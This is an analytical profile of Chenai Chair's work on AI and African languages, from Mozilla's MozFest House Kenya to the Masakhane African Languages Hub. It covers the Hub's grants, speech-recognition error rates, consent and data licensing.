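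### MozFest House Kenya

Mozilla held its annual festival in the region for the first time on 21 and 22 September 2023, in Nairobi. Mozilla Foundation's *MozFest House Kenya 2023 Wrap Up* reports more than 200 participants, while *Mozilla hosts first regional MozFest House in Kenya* (Kirwa, 2023) reports more than 300.

Chair opened and closed MozFest House Kenya. In Mozilla Foundation's *MozFest House Kenya Announces Keynote by Daniel Motaung*, she called it "an unapologetic regional convening to speak truth to power" on digital safety, digital rights and the accountability of technology companies. At the opening, she and Mozilla's J. Bob Alotta said they wanted people from the region to lead discussion of what trustworthy AI should look like there.

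The programme partly matched this aim. Rutendo Chabikwa and Nancy Salem, doctoral researchers at Oxford, presented a feminist analysis of African regional AI policies. They later argued in *Why adopting a feminist approach to tech governance can help ensure* that the festival showed what Africa contributes to the field. Other sessions covered digital identity schemes and the local curation of data for AI. Masakhane Web, a translation platform for African languages, won a showcase of five Mozilla-supported projects.

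The keynote speaker, Daniel Motaung, had moderated content for Meta through a contractor, Sama, at $2.20 an hour. When he was hired, he did not know he would be screening graphic images and videos. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued Meta.

### Her views on AI policy

The 2022 MozFest programme and MozFest's 2023 *Schedule changes* list Chair on panels about the Mradi but do not record her arguments. Her fullest published comments on AI from these years are those Kirwa reported from Nairobi in September 2023.

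Chair said there that technology from Silicon Valley can exclude Africans. She argued that it lacks their languages and often flags the way they interact as problematic. She wanted gatherings like the festival to work out what it would mean to put African communities at the centre. In an undated essay for the African School on Internet Governance, Chair asked who was shaping the discussion of AI and whether the technology would repeat existing discrimination, particularly against women.

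She used Sama as an example of why a place in the industry is not enough. She said large companies outsourced moderation to cheaper workers who earned little, saw harmful material and had no labour protections. The rationale was that any job helped with unemployment. She credited organised workers and the Kenyan courts with starting to hold Sama and Meta to account. Motaung, who was less satisfied with litigation, said at the same festival that workers could not rely on "cat and mouse court cases" and that real change would come through regulation, which a united workforce would have to demand.

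Chair also said that education was the core of trustworthy AI, because the people who built these technologies "were trained somewhere". She was speaking about a Mozilla scheme to teach responsible computing, which had just selected several Kenyan universities. Her example of Sama suggests that she put too much weight on training. A course may change what engineers choose to build, but contractors' wages and moderators' psychological care depend on labour law and its enforcement.

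In April 2024, Chair told Mutati (2024), in *Women & technology*, that anyone using technology to address a gender problem should first examine how policy and regulation treat gender inequity, and how cultural and social norms might help or hinder the solution. Her 2017 focus groups support this advice. She also recommended community centres for marginalised groups, and coding camps and AI bootcamps for women. These could build skills and give people a place to get online. However, household duties and partners' objections could keep some women away unless organisers involve families and choose suitable hours.

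In these years, Chair advised governments to protect workers and to check whether their rules address gender inequity. She expected companies to answer for the people they employ through contractors, and funders to back local people working on local problems. These are broad positions, none as specific as the audits and impact assessments she had proposed in 2020.

### Results and the question of who sets the terms

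The datasets are the most solid result of this period, since anyone can download them. By 2023, developers had trained a Kinyarwanda speech recognition model on Common Voice recordings. The effects of the voice grants are harder to judge. Speech Technology's *Mozilla's Common Voice Project Supports Projects in Africa* describes plans for a Kenyan chatbot on business registration, a Tanzanian advice service for small farmers and a Congolese project, Haki des femmes, to give women legal information. Haki des femmes may be the project on women's land rights in the DRC that Chair later recalled with pride to TechCabal. There is no record of how many women have used it.

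No documented change in law or government policy can be traced to Chair's work at Mozilla, though she did have access to policy circles. Another profile titled *Chenai Chair* lists her as a member of the Internet Governance Forum's advisory group and of a steering committee on online gender-based violence. The clearest attempt to influence AI policy came from a colleague, Mozilla fellow Kristophina Shilongo, who coordinated an open letter asking the African Union to let more Africans shape its AI policies. She drew lessons from the letter in Mozilla Foundation's *Learning and Impact* in August 2024. In Mozilla Foundation's *Tech Governance in Africa Will Grapple With the Same Old Problems*, she credited the Union with an extensive consultation on its AI white paper but saw room for improvement. She did not claim that the letter had changed the result.

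Some African groups have found the term "trustworthy AI" useful, although a critic could object that an American foundation defined it, chose the grantees and then invited Africans to discuss it. In *Reflecting on Trustworthy AI in Africa*, Iseniyi recounts a session that the African Internet Rights Alliance ran at Mozilla's 2024 festival in Zambia. Participants discussed transparency, privacy, fairness and accountability, and added concerns of their own, such as weak digital infrastructure. People who attend a Mozilla festival are unlikely to be the framework's harshest critics.

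The objection is stronger for the Common Voice licence. Some language communities told Krewer that they wanted stricter terms, which would reward local contributors and limit reuse by global companies. Mozilla required CC0, so they could accept it or leave. This is in tension with Chair's 2021 statement that people, "not profit-making companies, are the right guardians" of language online, because CC0 gives those companies the same free use as everyone else. CC0 also spares African start-ups the cost of collecting speech themselves, but that benefit does not explain why the speakers should have no say in the choice of licence.

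Chair came closest to answering this in her 2024 interview with Mutati, where she said that local needs drove Mozilla's approach. The grants partly support this, since applicants proposed their own projects. The same reasoning does not extend to the licence, which she did not address in the interview. In 2025 she was more critical of her field. Looking back on several employers, including Mozilla, she told TechCabal that she had grown tired of persuading funders that African projects had value, and of "having to prove that you are an expert in your own region".

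## African language data and the critique of extraction, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025 Chair has directed the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds speech recordings, text, tests and software in African languages. She now awards grants herself, but still has to raise the money for them. The Hub is part of the Masakhane Research Foundation and grew out of Masakhane, a pan-African community of language technology researchers that began in 2019. The Hub's funders are the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office.

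### The Hub's programmes

The Masakhane African Languages Hub aims to "empower one billion Africans by 2029" with AI tools in more than 50 languages, though a later statement of its plans gives the date as 2030. *From Data to Impact*, a paper by Hub staff members Gwadabe and Taban, puts the continent's population at about 1.5 billion and counts nearly a billion speakers of some 50 major languages. The Hub would have to reach almost all of these speakers to meet its goal, but most Africans still do not use mobile internet on their own device.

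The Hub works mainly through open calls for proposals. *Masakhane Hub Launches RFP to Build AI Datasets for 50 African Languages* (Onyeagoro, 2026) describes a January 2026 call with three parts: speech recordings in 18 languages, with attention to gender balance; studies of how AI models perform in everyday African settings; and combined image, text and speech data in 40 languages.

Chair set out the larger targets in an essay that April. The Hub plans to collect 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages, or 25,000 hours in total. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reported that another project, African Next Voices, had released 9,000 hours in 18 languages, then the largest known dataset of African languages. That also averages 500 hours per language, so the Hub's target for each language is realistic, but its total is nearly three times as large. The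 Hub is also funding benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, in up to 100 languages. If it reaches 100, then for at least half of them it will be able to show that a model does badly but will not have collected the speech data to improve it.

Project ECHO (Enhancing Communications for Her Opportunities) is the part of the programme closest to Chair's earlier research. Through it, the Hub will support four AI projects in livelihoods and low-risk areas of health that take account of women's circumstances. The Hub expects at least 20,000 women to "meaningfully benefit", but Chair's essay does not define a meaningful benefit. Counting the women who opened an app would show little about benefit, because Chair herself found that people with access can differ greatly in what they get out of it.

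The largest set of awards so far came in August 2026 from a programme called LINGUA Africa. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reported more than 800 applications from 64 countries, so about 3% succeeded. The original call, Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, suggested these maximum amounts:

| Type of project | Cash | Computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Creating data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
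| Developing models or tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Applications in health, farming and other sectors | $250,000 | $400,000 |

Accounts differ on whose grants the LINGUA Africa awards are. The Masakhane African Languages Hub says it leads the initiative and counts it as its third call for proposals. In *LINGUA Africa Open Call for Inclusive AI Language Projects* (2026), Microsoft names itself and three partners, including Masakhane, as joint founders and thanks the partners for helping to choose the winners. The grants are best described as a joint programme led by the Hub, because the partners supply money and computing and took part in the selection.

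The 26 projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Arusha Technical College will build an open dataset of Tanzanian Sign Language, and the Women Lawyers Association of Malawi will develop a Chichewa service to help women and girls get justice. Ushahidi, a Kenyan technology organisation, will work on Tonga, Tjwao and Doma, which have attracted much less attention than Kiswahili or Hausa. Microsoft lists 21 recipients with addresses in Africa, three in the United States, and one each in France and the United Arab Emirates.

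These awards fund future work, so it is too early to know what users will gain from them. The Hub's own tools were also at an early stage in 2026. In May, Masakhane invited people to test a platform where contributors label data, before its first full release (*We're looking for testers*, 2026).

### A word error rate of 10

Chair expects 500 hours of speech to be enough to adapt a model to a "useful" word error rate close to 10, meaning 10%. The rate compares the system's transcript with a correct one:

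word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose a nurse dictates ten words: "Take two tablets every morning after food for ten days." If the system writes "ten tablets" instead of "two tablets", it has made one substitution, and the word error rate is 10%. If it also leaves out "after" and adds "about" before "ten days", it has made three errors, and the rate is 30%.

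At a 10% error rate, a user would see about one mistake in every ten words. If mistakes fell at random, only about 35% of ten-word sentences would be fully correct. In practice, mistakes cluster in noisy recordings, unfamiliar accents and names, so many users would see cleaner text and some would see much worse. Someone asking for a weather forecast can usually tolerate this, but the nurse cannot, because the formula counts a wrong dose the same as a missing "the".

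The figure is also hard to compare across languages. One isiZulu word often expresses what takes several words in English, so a single wrong prefix makes the whole word an error. The 10% is also an average, so the system may not work equally well for women and men.

Chair's estimate of 500 hours is well below the 2,000 that Krewer estimated for a general system of near-human quality. The two figures are compatible because Chair is describing fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a model already trained on other recordings, and she promises only a useful result. But she does not name the model or the test recordings behind her estimate, and a system with a 10% error rate on sentences read aloud in a quiet room could make many more errors in a busy clinic.

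### The language gap as a safety problem

Chair makes her main argument for this work in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* (2026), a response to an Economist article of 18 March 2026 on how leading models perform worse outside English. She asks readers to imagine an AI system that gives reliable health guidance in English but weaker or misleading answers in ChiShona, Hausa or isiZulu. A clinic that used it would treat patients by unequal standards. She adds that AI is spreading in Africa faster than developers are making it robust in African languages. Without intervention, she expects a two-tier system in which English speakers get the better tools.

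She gives four technical causes. Models learn from far more text in English than in African languages. They split words into fragments called tokens, and a splitter designed around English tends to break African words into many small pieces, which makes them slower and more expensive to process. African researchers have limited computing power. Finally, many models in effect reason through English, so meaning can get lost in translation both into and out of it.

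The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. Equity depends on whether isiZulu speakers get answers as good as those English speakers get, while safety depends on whether the answers meet a minimum standard. Closing the gap would not make a clinical tool safe if it were equally bad in both languages, and a tool that was slightly worse in isiZulu could still be safe. The alternative to using the tool also matters, since a patient who cannot reach a nurse may be better off with an imperfect tool, provided it recognises emergencies.

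Chair says accuracy sometimes falls enough to raise questions about safety, but she gives no test scores, so readers cannot tell from her essay how large the gap is for any particular model or language. Models have also changed since March. A convincing test would put the same clinical questions to a current model in English and isiZulu, including the mixed languages and dialects that patients actually use. Clinicians who speak both languages would mark the answers and count the harmful ones separately. The Hub's studies of models in everyday settings could supply this evidence. Until then, her clinic example is a good reason to test a tool in each language before deployment, but it does not show that current tools are harming patients. Project ECHO is limited to low-risk health, which is consistent with that caution.

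### "Follow the money"

In February 2026 Chair was much more critical of the sudden interest in African languages. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and two partner organisations interviewed her before the AI Impact Summit in India. The interview appeared as Chair (2026) in *Linguistic Diversity*, and the podcast Computer Says Maybe broadcast a longer version of some passages.

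Chair recalled that before the pandemic, people laughed her and her colleagues "out of rooms" for talking about AI in Africa, because they thought the continent's problem was getting online. Companies had data but little interest in markets that promised no profit. Now, she argued, those markets are opening, and linguistic diversity has become a popular cause. She advised people to "follow the money" and compared the current interest with earlier enthusiasm for mobile phones as a development tool, the subject of her master's thesis.

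The timing fits her explanation but does not prove it. Developers can now add a language with much less data than before, which makes the work cheaper whatever their motive. Some of the money also comes from governments and charities that have no AI products to sell. Her advice works best as a question to each funder about what it will be able to do with the data afterwards.

Chair then described risks that remain even if the funders mean well. Once software can transcribe a language, states and companies can monitor what its speakers say without employing people to listen. Some countries have weak data protection laws, so contributors may not know what will happen to their recordings. Choosing some languages over others can also worsen political tensions. The Hub cannot avoid this risk, because it has chosen about 50 languages from more than 2,000. Choosing the most widely spoken languages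 reaches the most people, but these often already have political weight. The LINGUA grants for smaller languages partly compensate for this.

Chair also did not want Africans to be "just dataset collectors" while others built and sold the products. She called for African companies to take part, so that contributors would see tools as well as requests for recordings. She objected that people who had worked on their languages for years could miss the meetings where others decided on governance, because they could not afford the flight or get a visa in time.

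Chair said that large companies' systems still miss cultural detail. A generative AI tool had once offered her a name that "sounded like it's African" but belonged to no language. This single anecdote doesn't establish how often systems produce such plausible imitations.

Chair wants speech tools that do not sound predominantly male, but recruitment alone may not solve this, because the norms that restrict women's phone use can also keep them from recording. Her solution is to bring everyone into the discussion, including the chief or village headman who "signs off on this exercise". Collectors may well need his agreement to work in a village, but he may share the norms that exclude women, and his permission cannot replace theirs. A project would need to ask women separately and let them decline without telling him.

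### Who owns a language, and who can refuse

Some communities do not want anyone to digitise their language. Chair described younger people who wanted to record their language to connect with their families, and elders who answered "absolutely not". On the Computer Says Maybe podcast, she recalled someone on a project who feared that a recorded voice could be used in witchcraft. She called this a valid point, grounded in that person's culture.

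Chair's rule is that a project should clearly record a community's refusal and accept that the work will not happen. She admitted that this creates a "vacuum of governance", because others will still press for the language to go online, and said, "I don't have the answer." She and her colleagues keep asking who owns a language and who can give permission to collect it. She suggested involving state-recognised language councils and finding out how each community normally gives its agreement.

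Consent is difficult because one person can agree to share a recording, but the language belongs to many people. If each speaker decides alone, a young person can supply data on a language that the elders wanted to protect, but if the elders decide for everyone, they can prevent her from using her own language online. State councils could settle such disputes, but Chair had just warned that states might use language data for surveillance and favour some languages over others.

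Refusal also binds only those who agree to respect it. The Hub can decline to fund a dataset, but it cannot stop a company from collecting radio broadcasts or public videos in the same language. If refusals were listed in a shared public register, later collectors could at least not claim that they did not know. Listing small communities would require care, since it could draw attention to people who had asked for privacy.

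### People who work on data

Extractive data collection means taking data from people or communities who gain little from it and have no say in its use. Chair's criticism in 2026 was mainly about speakers who contribute their language. Neither the interview nor the April essay discusses the pay or contracts of content moderators or of annotators, who label data for AI. In 2023 she criticised the treatment of moderators at Sama, but she has written much less about such workers than about women's access, data protection or language.

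Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) document these jobs in more detail in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. They worked with the African Content Moderators Union to survey 81 current and former workers, nearly all of them moderators. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with average monthly earnings of $590 in Kenya, where most of them lived. The union distributed the survey through its own network, and 67 of the 81 were unemployed at the time, so the sample may overrepresent people with grievances. The survey is strong evidence that such conditions exist, but not of how common they are across the continent.

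The AI Now Institute interviewed Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, for the same series as Chair. Kinyua asked for normal hours, medical cover and the right to know which company she was working for. A community licence would not give her any of these, but the Hub could address them by setting minimum pay and conditions for anyone its grantees hire to record, transcribe or label data.

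### Taking the funders' money

Chair's work at the Hub still depends on persuading funders, which she had told TechCabal she was tired of doing. Her advice to follow the money also applies to the Hub. Google and Microsoft sell AI and cloud computing. In its call, Microsoft offered LINGUA grantees credits for both companies' cloud services, and for the largest projects the suggested maximum in credits exceeded the cash. Projects that build their systems on these services may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. Microsoft also expected every project to contribute openly licensed resources, which the funders' own developers could use too.

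None of this shows the companies have influenced Chair's views, and she criticised the industry publicly while taking its money. The grants also pay for work that few others would fund. But the companies stand to gain from the programme in the way she described.

The Hub's stated safeguards appear in Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, which Chair's former employer published:

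- contributors receive full information about the use of their data, in a language and format they understand;
- collectors use data only for the purposes to which people agreed;
- communities receive fair compensation, access to the resulting technology and a say in its use;
- partnerships go beyond the usual relationship of funder and recipient, and the value they create mainly benefits Africans.

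The same text calls for independent African computing infrastructure and says that the Hub influences global funders, but it gives no example of a funder that changed its terms. The cloud credits fit poorly with the call for independence, although African projects need computing power now and local infrastructure will take years to build.

The safeguard limiting what data can be used for is the hardest to reconcile with open data. CC0, the Common Voice licence, sets no such limit. A woman who agreed to help build a health service could find her voice in a commercial product or a surveillance system. Collectors could ask her to agree to all future uses, but then the limit would mean very little. Creative Commons, the organisation behind CC0, acknowledges that its licences cannot prevent extractive reuse. It also notes that funders often require CC0 or CC BY, which requires only that users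 credit the source.

Chair sits on that organisation's advisory council, according to her biography on the Masakhane African Languages Hub's website. This is a different role from board membership.

The best-known alternative is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which African researchers developed. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, describes it as a tiered licence that gives different users different terms and requires those better able to pay to share benefits. Mozilla, which had insisted on CC0, commissioned his report. According to CIPIT's *NOODL*, Maseno University in Kenya used the licence in 2025 for datasets in Dholuo.

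Open licences still have practical advantages. A start-up in Kampala can use the data at once without a lawyer, and researchers can combine 50 datasets that share the same terms. Standard terms matter especially for small languages, because developers working on them may have to pool data from several sources. Restrictions are also hard to enforce, since a community may never learn that a company trained a model on its recordings.

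The case for community control rests on the difference between consenting to a use of data and owning the data, which Melissa Omino, CIPIT's director, explained at a 2025 panel. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) summarises the event, where the lawyer Deshni Govender also pointed out that extraction happens within African countries. This is a problem for any licence that gives easier terms to African users, since a company in Nairobi can exploit a rural community as easily as a company in California can.

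No single licence suits all of the Hub's data. Open terms make sense for sentences from public documents and for recordings whose speakers have knowingly accepted any use. Health conversations, oral traditions and recordings from communities with reservations need controlled access and someone who can refuse requests. The LINGUA call leaves some room for this because it includes "documentation and governance" alongside open licences. If the Hub published each grant's licence, rates of pay and any refusals, outsiders could check whether its safeguards had affected the terms.
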